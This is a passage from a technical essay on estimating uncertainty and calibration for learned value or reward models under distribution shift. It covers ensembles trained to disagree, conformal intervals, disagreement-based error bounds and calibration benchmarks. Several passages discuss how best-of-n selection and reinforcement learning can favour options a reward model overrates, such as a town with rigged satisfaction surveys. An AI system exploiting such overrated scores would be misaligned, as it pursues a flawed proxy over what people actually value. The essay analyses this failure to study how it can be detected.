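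These two results are compatible because detection depends on the order of the disagreement values, not their size. Suppose disagreement falls from 0.40 to 0.10 on clothing and from 0.10 to 0.01 on digits as the networks get wider. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.09, but the two groups may overlap less. A threshold of 0.2 that worked for the narrow networks would now miss the clothing, while a new threshold set using the wide networks would catch it. Kirsch also cites earlier work in which wider networks became much worse at detection when trained on photographs, so the digits result may not be typical.

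If the differences survive inside a wide network, it should be possible to recover them. Kirsch took one trained digit classifier and searched for ten subsets of its weights that each still classified the training digits well but overlapped as little as possible. The ten subsets disagreed with one another nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. But when both were judged by the entropy of their predictions, the subsets were worse than the original network at recognizing images of clothing as unfamiliar.

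For large pretrained image models, Kirsch used a simpler method. These models usually average information from all parts of an image before classifying it. Kirsch removed that step to get a separate prediction for each part, and used the disagreement between these predictions as the uncertainty estimate. In several models, the estimate helped rank predictions by how likely they were to be wrong, but calibration often got worse, and Kirsch describes the results as mixed.

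Extraction can recover disagreement that averaging has hidden, but there is none to recover if every part of the network has learned the same wrong rule. In the town with rigged surveys, extraction would help only if some part of the network responded to how people live, which ordinary training does not encourage.

### Training members to differ

A more direct remedy is to give it one. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn train several output heads on one network to fit the labelled data while giving different answers on new, unlabelled examples. The method minimises

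$$\sum_i L(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i; f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i R(f_i)$$

The first term is the usual loss of each head $f_i$ on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled examples, which measures how well one head's answers predict the other's. The third penalises a head whose overall mix of answers on those examples is far from what the developer expects. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

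Suppose the unlabelled examples are 100 towns, 25 with each combination of reported satisfaction and living well. If both heads judge by satisfaction, each head's answers can be predicted exactly from the other's, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If one judges by satisfaction and the other by how people live, the mutual information is zero, so training favours this pair. Reversing one head's answers in the first pair would leave the mutual information at 1 bit, because a head that always gives the opposite answer is just as predictable. A head that called every new town good would also bring the mutual information to zero, which is why the objective needs the third term.

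Lee, Yao and Finn tried this on a problem with the same structure. The labelled points came from two opposite quadrants of a plane, so the horizontal and vertical coordinates predicted the label equally well. The unlabelled points came from all four quadrants. Two heads learned to fit the labelled points, then diverged until they relied on different coordinates. Together they spanned the straight-line boundaries that fit the data, whereas an ordinary ensemble, whose members differed only by chance, did not.

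Once the heads differ, a few labels on new examples can show which head to keep. One reliable judgment of the town with rigged surveys would be enough to choose between the two heads above. This is close to the inductive ambiguity identification that MIRI's researchers asked for, since people can use the disagreement to find the question they should answer.

*Agree to Disagree* (2022) makes the general case for such methods. A single model that fits the training data may be very far from the best model for new data, but an ensemble spread across all the solutions that fit should contain at least one close to it. The argument works only if some solution that fits the training data is also right about the new data. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues have applied a similar idea to human values, which they call "value extrapolation". A system would construct several reward functions that fit its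 training data but assign different rewards in new situations, and then act cautiously or ask people which one they meant.

### What training for disagreement can't reach

These methods need unlabelled samples of the new options. If the unlabelled towns also have both features or neither, nothing trains the heads to separate satisfaction from living well. A developer could use the candidates that best-of-n generates as the unlabelled set, which would at least match the options under consideration. But the second term averages over the whole set. If only one of 10,000 candidates is a rigged town, disagreeing about it barely changes the objective, so the heads will learn to differ about common kinds of novelty instead, and selection may still pick the rigged town.

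The opposite problem is too much disagreement. Suppose each head has a weight $w$ for standing on water, which affects its score for the good town on floating platforms. No judged town stands on water, so $w = 10$ and $w = -10$ fit the comparisons equally well. Heads free to use any weights can disagree about the floating town as strongly as about the rigged one, and also about a town with an unusual flag or a long name. Such an ensemble flags everything unfamiliar, as a novelty score does, but uses more compute.

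The heads are useful only if they are limited to rules that someone might plausibly hold. A developer can restrict the size of the weights, the number of heads or the features the heads may use. A pretrained network also limits them, because it represents some things more readily than others. Each restriction is an assumption about what people value. A restriction that stops the heads from using long names is helpful, but if it also rules out the correct value function, the heads will again agree on the wrong score. If there are only two heads, they might also differ only on something trivial, such as the colour of the town hall, while both rely on the surveys.

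Even well-chosen heads must all fit the judged data, so this kind of training can only expose errors that come from gaps in that data. If the judges overrated the towns they saw, perhaps because every description left out the same harm, each head has to reproduce their mistake to fit. The first term of the objective would penalize a head that disagreed, and training would move it back toward the judges' ratings.

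## Can calibration be checked on options that nobody has judged?

Tangsali and colleagues could correct their ensemble's error bands because they had 100 cars with known answers. Developers can correct a value model's probabilities the same way wherever people have judged similar options. For a town with rigged surveys, or any other option outside the judged range, the model still gives a probability, but developers have no human choices to compare it with.

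### Two worlds with the same judgments

Suppose a value model in the towns example has learned $u = 1.39$ and $v = 0.61$. The town with rigged surveys then scores 1.39 points more than a bad town, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 80 percent probability that people will prefer it. People's real values may match the model's, or people may dislike false reports of satisfaction so much that only 20 percent would prefer the rigged town.

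| | 80 percent world | 20 percent world |
|---|---|---|
| True value of reported satisfaction ($u$) | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| True value of living well ($v$) | 0.61 | 3.39 |
| People prefer a good town to a bad one | 88% | 88% |
| People prefer the rigged town to a bad one | 80% | 20% |
| Model's calibration error on judged comparisons | 0 | 0 |
| Model's calibration error on the new comparison | 0 | 0.6 |

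More comparisons of good towns with bad ones, whether for training or testing, would look the same in both worlds. So any procedure that uses only the existing judgments, the model and descriptions of the new towns must give the same estimate of calibration error in both. An estimate of zero is correct in the 80 percent world but wrong by 0.6 in the 20 percent world.

Making the model less confident doesn't help much. If it gave 50 percent instead of 80, it would be wrong by 30 points in both worlds. Someone who considers the two worlds equally likely might still choose 50 percent, and over many problems like this one that choice would be well calibrated if half of them turned out each way. The judged data contain no evidence that half of them would, either.

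An interval for the share of people who prefer the rigged town has to include both 20 and 80 percent to be right in both worlds. More extreme values of $u$ also fit the judgments, so the only interval that is sure to be right runs from 0 to 100 percent. Similarly, a prediction set for a single choice has to contain both towns if it is to include the actual choice at least 80 percent of the time in both worlds, so it rules out neither town.

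A few judgments of the new kind would be enough to distinguish the two worlds, though the option would then no longer be one that nobody has judged. If ten people compared the rigged town with a bad one, and we concluded that we were in the 80 percent world whenever six or more preferred the rigged town, we would be right at least about 97 percent of the time in either world.

### Accuracy without labels

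*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved a general version of this result for classifiers. In their setting, a researcher knows the exact distribution of familiar inputs and their labels, and the exact distribution of new inputs, but has no labels for the new ones. Without further assumptions, the researcher can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if this knowledge also fixes the probability of each label for each new input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could construct the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is as hard as finding that classifier.

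Suppose two different sets of choice probabilities for comparisons of two responses both fit everything the researcher knows. On some group of new comparisons, one set gives the first response a higher chance of winning than the other set does. Two classifiers could give opposite answers on this group and the same answers everywhere else. The gap between their accuracies would depend on which set of probabilities is true, so the researcher can't know the accuracy of both.

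The result also applies to calibration. We know the probabilities that a model gives, but not how often people's choices match its predictions at each level of confidence. If we knew those frequencies, we could average them, weighted by the number of predictions at each level, to get the model's accuracy. A method that found the frequencies for any model would therefore also find any model's accuracy, which the proposition rules out.

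Calibration on unjudged options can be estimated by making assumptions, but different assumptions can give different answers. Suppose that half of the judged towns are good, and that 80 percent of good towns and 20 percent of bad ones have many parks. A model correctly gives a town with many parks an 80 percent chance of being good, and a town with few parks a 20 percent chance. Among some new, unjudged towns, 68 percent have many parks. One possible assumption is that planners have built more parks, and a town with a given number of parks is good as often as before. In that case, the model remains perfectly calibrated. This is an example of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

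Alternatively, 80 percent of the new towns may be good, while good and bad towns are each as likely to have many parks as before. This is label shift. Then 94 percent of the towns with many parks and 50 percent of those with few are good, so the model's probabilities are too low by 14 and 30 points. The number of parks would be the same under both explanations. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that a method that works under one of these assumptions can fail under the other.

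They also propose a practical estimator, which picks a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar test cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. The estimated error rate on new cases is the share of them that fall below the same threshold. If a model is wrong on 10 percent of familiar cases and has confidence below 0.6 on 10 percent of them, the threshold is 0.6. If 25 percent of the new cases fall below 0.6, the estimated accuracy is 75 percent. In tests on images and text, Garg and colleagues found this method two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, but they note that it must fail on some shifts. For example, it would give the same estimate in the 80 percent and 20 percent worlds.

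### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Ensembles appear to make it possible to measure error without labels. For *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds. They found that the share of new pictures on which two networks disagreed nearly equalled the share that each got wrong. On a standard set of small photographs, networks that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on 30.7 percent of pictures and were wrong on 33.7 percent.

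It is surprising that the rate at which two networks disagree can match their error rate, because two networks that make identical mistakes never disagree, while two that make mistakes on entirely different inputs disagree twice as often as each is wrong. Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate equals the error rate, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data. Calibration here treats the share of members that choose an answer as the probability that the answer is correct.

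In a group of comparisons where 80 percent of ensemble members choose the first response, two members drawn at random disagree with probability $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. If the ensemble is calibrated, people also choose the first response in 80 percent of these comparisons. By the same calculation, a random member then disagrees with people's choice, and is therefore wrong, with probability 0.32.

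In the 20 percent world, the members still disagree 32 percent of the time because their predictions haven't changed, but their error rate is now $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.68$. If all members share an error and agree completely, the estimated error rate is zero.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that the argument is circular. We can know that disagreement equals error on new data only if we know that the ensemble is calibrated on that data, and checking calibration requires labels. With labels, they write, "we might just as well use the labels directly" to measure the error. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their paper.

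Kirsch and Gal also show that the disagreement rate is the error rate that the ensemble's own probabilities predict. A single model that gives 80 percent to one response and 20 percent to the other yields the same 0.32. Disagreement therefore adds no outside evidence about whether those probabilities are right.

In practice, the equality sometimes holds even when the test data differ from the training data. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error in nine of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were classifiers trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and those trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Nobody could have identified these three exceptions without labels for the test pictures.

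### Intervals from held-out judgments

Conformal prediction doesn't need a calibrated model. It builds intervals from the errors that the model makes on judged options, in the following way when people give numerical ratings:

1. Set aside some judged options that the model did not train on.
2. Measure how far the model's score is from the rating of each one.
3. Sort these errors. For $n$ options and a target of 90 percent, take the error at position $0.9(n+1)$.
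4. Put an interval extending that far in both directions around every new score.

With 99 options set aside, the interval extends on either side of the model's prediction by the 90th smallest error. If a new option comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ordering, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. This argument works for any model, because a worse model gets wider intervals. The 90 percent is an average over options, so the intervals could cover all ordinary towns and none of a rare kind.

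The argument fails if the new option comes from a different distribution than the judged ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed this in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), using measurements of aerofoil noise. Intervals meant to cover 90 percent of cases covered 90.2 percent of the ordinary test set, but only 82.2 percent after the researchers resampled it to favour low frequencies and high values of one airflow measurement.

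Their correction gives more weight to the held-out cases that resemble the new ones. Each case's weight, $w(x)$, is the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one. With the exact weights, coverage returned to 90.8 percent. The guarantee holds only if new inputs lie within the support of the held-out data and the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged.

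The method appropriately widens its intervals as an option approaches the edge of the support. The new option also has a weight, and the formula treats its unknown error as infinite. Suppose the 99 held-out options have a total weight of 99. If the new option's weight is above 11, it makes up more than 10 percent of the combined weight, and the 90 percent interval becomes infinitely wide. Beyond the edge, the ratio would require division by zero, so the guarantee no longer applies. This is consistent with the example of the two worlds, where only an uninformative interval was safe. In practice, developers have to estimate the ratio, and if the features they use don't distinguish honest surveys from rigged ones, the estimate would treat the rigged town as ordinary.

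Both conditions can hold for best-of-n. Suppose that people have rated 1,000 responses from the generator that will produce the candidates. Selection changes which responses turn up but not how people would rate them, and the weights can be calculated. If a response outscores a share $F$ of the generator's responses to its prompt, its weight is $nF^{n-1}$, which is how many times as often best-of-n selects responses like it as the generator produces them. For $n = 100$, the weight is 100 at the top and practically zero at the median.

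Nearly all the weight therefore falls on the few rated responses that the model scored highest. Tibshirani and colleagues cite a standard formula for effective sample size, which divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. By that measure, the 1,000 ratings are equivalent to about 20 equally weighted ones. With 12,500 candidates, the largest pool in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, a 90 percent interval for a winner at the very top of the score distribution would stay infinite until people had rated about 112,500 responses.

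### Conformal intervals for reward models

The interval-predicting reward model of Pan and colleagues uses conformal prediction, with 20 percent of the training data held out. Its coverage guarantee holds only for responses from the same distribution as the held-out data, so it no longer applies once reinforcement learning has changed what the language model writes. A second theorem shows that coverage is roughly correct for almost every individual response, but only if the held-out set grows without limit and the predicted ranges converge to the true distribution of ratings.

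Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shift may make the intervals unreliable, and leave recalibration during training to future work. On one of their ordinary test sets, the mean squared error was 0.611 for a random half of the responses and 0.387 for the half with the narrowest intervals. Neither figure measures how often the intervals would contain the ratings of responses written late in training.

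Weighting would be possible in principle if people had rated responses from the language model's starting version, because a language model's probability for any text can be calculated exactly. But the weights quickly grow very large as training changes the model. At a KL divergence of 10 from the starting version, a typical new response is about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as probable as it was at the start. A finite 90 percent interval would then require roughly 200,000 rated responses.

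*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) addresses the case where new and held-out inputs barely overlap. The method weights the held-out inputs, with a fixed upper limit on the weights, so that they match the new ones on average. An optional step drops new inputs that the held-out data don't support, and the coverage result then applies only to the rest. On predictions of molecular properties, the method reduced the gap between actual and intended coverage by more than half compared with existing approaches.

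The user sets the minimum share of new inputs that this method must keep. If that minimum is 90 percent but only 60 percent of the new inputs overlap with the held-out data, the method has to keep some that don't overlap. Laghuvarapu and colleagues justify assuming that the relation is unchanged by noting that physical laws govern how molecules behave. No comparable law ensures that people will apply the same standards to a new kind of town.

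### A bound from the worst plausible critic

We could try to bound the error on new data instead of estimating it. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) does this by training a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on familiar inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on new ones. This resembles training ensemble heads to differ, but its purpose is to find out how wrong the original classifier could be.

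Let $d(h,h')$ be the share of inputs on which the classifier $h$ and the critic $h'$ disagree, and $\epsilon(h)$ the classifier's error rate. The bound is

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + d_{\text{new}}(h,h') - d_{\text{old}}(h,h') + \text{sampling error}$$

The classifier makes an error when it disagrees with the correct label, so if the critic always gave the correct label, the two sides of the bound would be equal apart from sampling error. The bound holds if the classifier's disagreement with the critic rises from familiar to new inputs by at least as much as its disagreement with the correct labels does.

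For example, suppose a reward model is wrong on 10 percent of familiar comparisons, and the critic disagrees with it on 5 percent of those and 45 percent of the new ones. The upper bound on the model's error rate for the new comparisons is $10 + 45 - 5 = 50$ percent, plus about 3 points for sampling error with 10,000 comparisons in each set and a 95 percent confidence level. Its accuracy on them is therefore at least 47 percent, so if its average confidence is 90 percent, it is overconfident by at most 43 points on average.

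Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on many image data sets and found that it held "effectively 100% of the time", with a few violations for one type of learned representation. It remained informative even when accuracy fell by as much as 70 percent. They say that the assumption about the critic is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. But it is easier to reason about whether this assumption is plausible than about whether a model is calibrated on data it has never seen.

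Rosenfeld and Garg's critics are linear functions of features the network learned from the familiar data. If those features separate reported satisfaction from living well, a critic can judge towns by how people live, agreeing with the model on every judged town and disagreeing on every rigged one. The bound on the error for rigged towns is then 100 percent, which is correct but uninformative. If the features merge the two, no critic can treat a rigged town differently from a good one, and the bound will be low even if the model is wrong every time. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that when every reasonably simple rule consistent with the data implies a low error, a low error is more likely than a very complex truth. This is plausible for recognising objects in photographs but harder to defend for human values, which may well not be simple in terms of the features a reward model has learned.

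### Tests where labels exist

All these methods rely on an assumption that the judged data can't confirm, so researchers look for evidence that it tends to hold. They take data from a different source, hide the labels, apply the method, then use the labels to check how well it worked.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), by Ovadia and colleagues, was an influential early test of calibration. One method it tested was temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's scores by one number, chosen to make the probabilities fit held-out data. According to the summary in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), by Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, temperature scaling works on familiar data but often fails when the data shift even moderately.

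Lehmann and colleagues found the same failure in satellite-image classifiers. They trained simple classifiers on the fixed features of 16 image networks and tested them on pictures with added cloud, blur or sensor noise. For networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the average calibration error was 0.034 on clean pictures. It rose to 0.400 with cloud at the third of five severity levels, and was 0.403 after temperature scaling. For networks pretrained on everyday photographs, the error under the same cloud was 0.241 before scaling and 0.251 after.

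This happens because the researchers choose the divisor once, using clean pictures, so it doesn't account for cloud. Average accuracy across the 16 networks fell from 84 to 34 percent at that level of cloud, and nearly all the miscalibration was overconfidence. Calibration on clean pictures also barely predicted which networks would be well calibrated under cloud (rank correlation 0.07).

Other remedies helped only partly. Ensembles of five classifiers on the same fixed features reduced the error somewhat at the middle level of cloud, but increased it at the highest level for one network. Replacing the usual last layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the error under heavy cloud, but tripled it on clean pictures, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

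Results for language models on milder shifts are more encouraging. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, noticed that models are often best calibrated early in fine-tuning, and that later training makes them much more confident but only slightly more accurate. Their method keeps a copy of the early model and penalises the final one for moving away from the copy's predictions and from probabilities derived from the copy's features. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on easy science questions with multiple-choice answers and then tested it on other sets of questions:

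| Test questions | Calibration error, ordinary training | Calibration error, with early copy | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with early copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science (familiar) | 6.5% | 1.7% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| Other science (SciQ) | 6.7% | 2.5% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Harder science (ARC-Challenge) | 18.3% | 9.3% | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 25.4% | 12.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% |

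The method cut calibration error by about half or more on all three new sets, but lowered accuracy by about two points on one of them. Calibration error on the common-sense questions was still 12.5 percent, about seven times the 1.7 percent on the familiar, easy science questions. A developer who had checked only the science questions would have had no reason to expect an error that large.

The choice of shift can make a method look better than it is. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of predicting performance without labels, including Garg and colleagues' confidence threshold and a method that uses agreement between models. It used 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted data sets. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions such as added noise, which earlier papers had mostly used for testing, but generally failed on natural shifts such as new camera locations or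 new groups of people. Rosenfeld and Garg found that three earlier methods were accurate on average but usually overestimated accuracy, and that the overestimates were larger when true accuracy was lower.

When a language model searches for responses with high scores, the responses it finds are much more like a natural shift than like added noise. They may be worse than either, because the search favours responses that the value model overrates. None of the tests described here used such responses.

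### Ranking options by reliability

An uncertainty estimate can rank options correctly without giving correct probabilities. Suppose a model assigns confidences of 95, 90 and 85 percent to three groups of predictions whose actual accuracies are 70, 50 and 30 percent. Someone with time to review only a third of the predictions can still use the ranking to start with the least reliable. But the probabilities are far too high to use for deciding whether a prediction is safe to act on without review.

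Kirsch and Gal found that ensemble disagreement can track error even when calibration is poor. They trained 25 image classifiers on one data set and tested them on another with the same kinds of object but with some pictures from a different source. Calibration was worse on the second data set overall, and it got worse as the classifiers disagreed more. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, though the calibration theory could not explain why.

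Ranking options by uncertainty requires a weaker assumption than calibration does: that the model is wrong more often on options where its uncertainty is higher. The judged data can't confirm that assumption for new options either. If a model assigns 95 percent confidence to its predictions for one unfamiliar group of options and 80 percent for another, it could still be more accurate on the second group without contradicting any existing judgment.

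In the satellite study, confidence also became a poor way to rank predictions under the heavier shifts. On clean pictures, discarding the least confident tenth of predictions raised accuracy. As the cloud thickened, this gain shrank towards zero because many wrong predictions had high confidence.

If the order does hold, a small number of new judgments can supply the missing probabilities. Judging a hundred randomly chosen options at one level of uncertainty gives the accuracy at that level to within about 10 percentage points. The judged options have to resemble the ones the system will use. A random sample of candidates would be a poor guide to the winner of a large best-of-n selection, because selection favours options that the model overrates.

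### Options without a settled judgment

All of these tests had a correct answer, which the researchers hid. For many value questions, it isn't obvious what that answer would be.

If people disagree, the natural target is the share who would choose each option, which depends on who is asked. Suppose all younger judges and 60 percent of older ones prefer a new town. A model that predicts 80 percent is calibrated for a panel with equal numbers of each, but 20 points too low for the younger judges and 20 points too high for the older ones. If three quarters of the panel are older, the correct figure is 70 percent. Evaluators therefore have to choose a panel before they can check whether the model is calibrated.

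A probability of 80 percent is also ambiguous. It may mean that 80 percent of people prefer the first option in every such comparison, or that everyone prefers the first option in 80 percent of the comparisons and the second in the rest. With one judge per comparison, the data look the same and the model is calibrated in both cases. Two judges of the same comparison would agree 68 percent of the time in the first case and always in the second. Developers therefore need judgments from more than one person on the same comparison to tell whether a model's uncertainty reflects disagreement among people or gaps in what it has learned.

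Sometimes a single person has no stable view. People might prefer the town with rigged surveys 80 percent of the time when its description opens with the satisfaction figures, but 20 percent of the time when it opens with how people live. Both rates would then be real, and which one a test found would depend on how the question was worded. The assumption that the relation between options and judgments stays the same fails here too, since the same town gets different judgments.

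One response is to define the target as the result of a procedure, such as the choice people make after spending an hour with an independent audit of the town. Developers could then check the model's calibration by running the procedure on a sample. But the model would still only predict the procedure's result. If the audit misses something important, a model that correctly predicts people's choices will be calibrated but misleading.

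People have no trusted way to judge some options, perhaps because the consequences take generations to appear or because no one understands the proposal well enough. We might say that the model should predict what people would conclude with unlimited time and information. That may be the right ideal, but we can't observe those conclusions to check the predictions. In the towns example, ten judgments were enough to tell the two worlds apart, but here there are none to collect. Tests on hidden labels don't help, because they use only cases that somebody was able to label.
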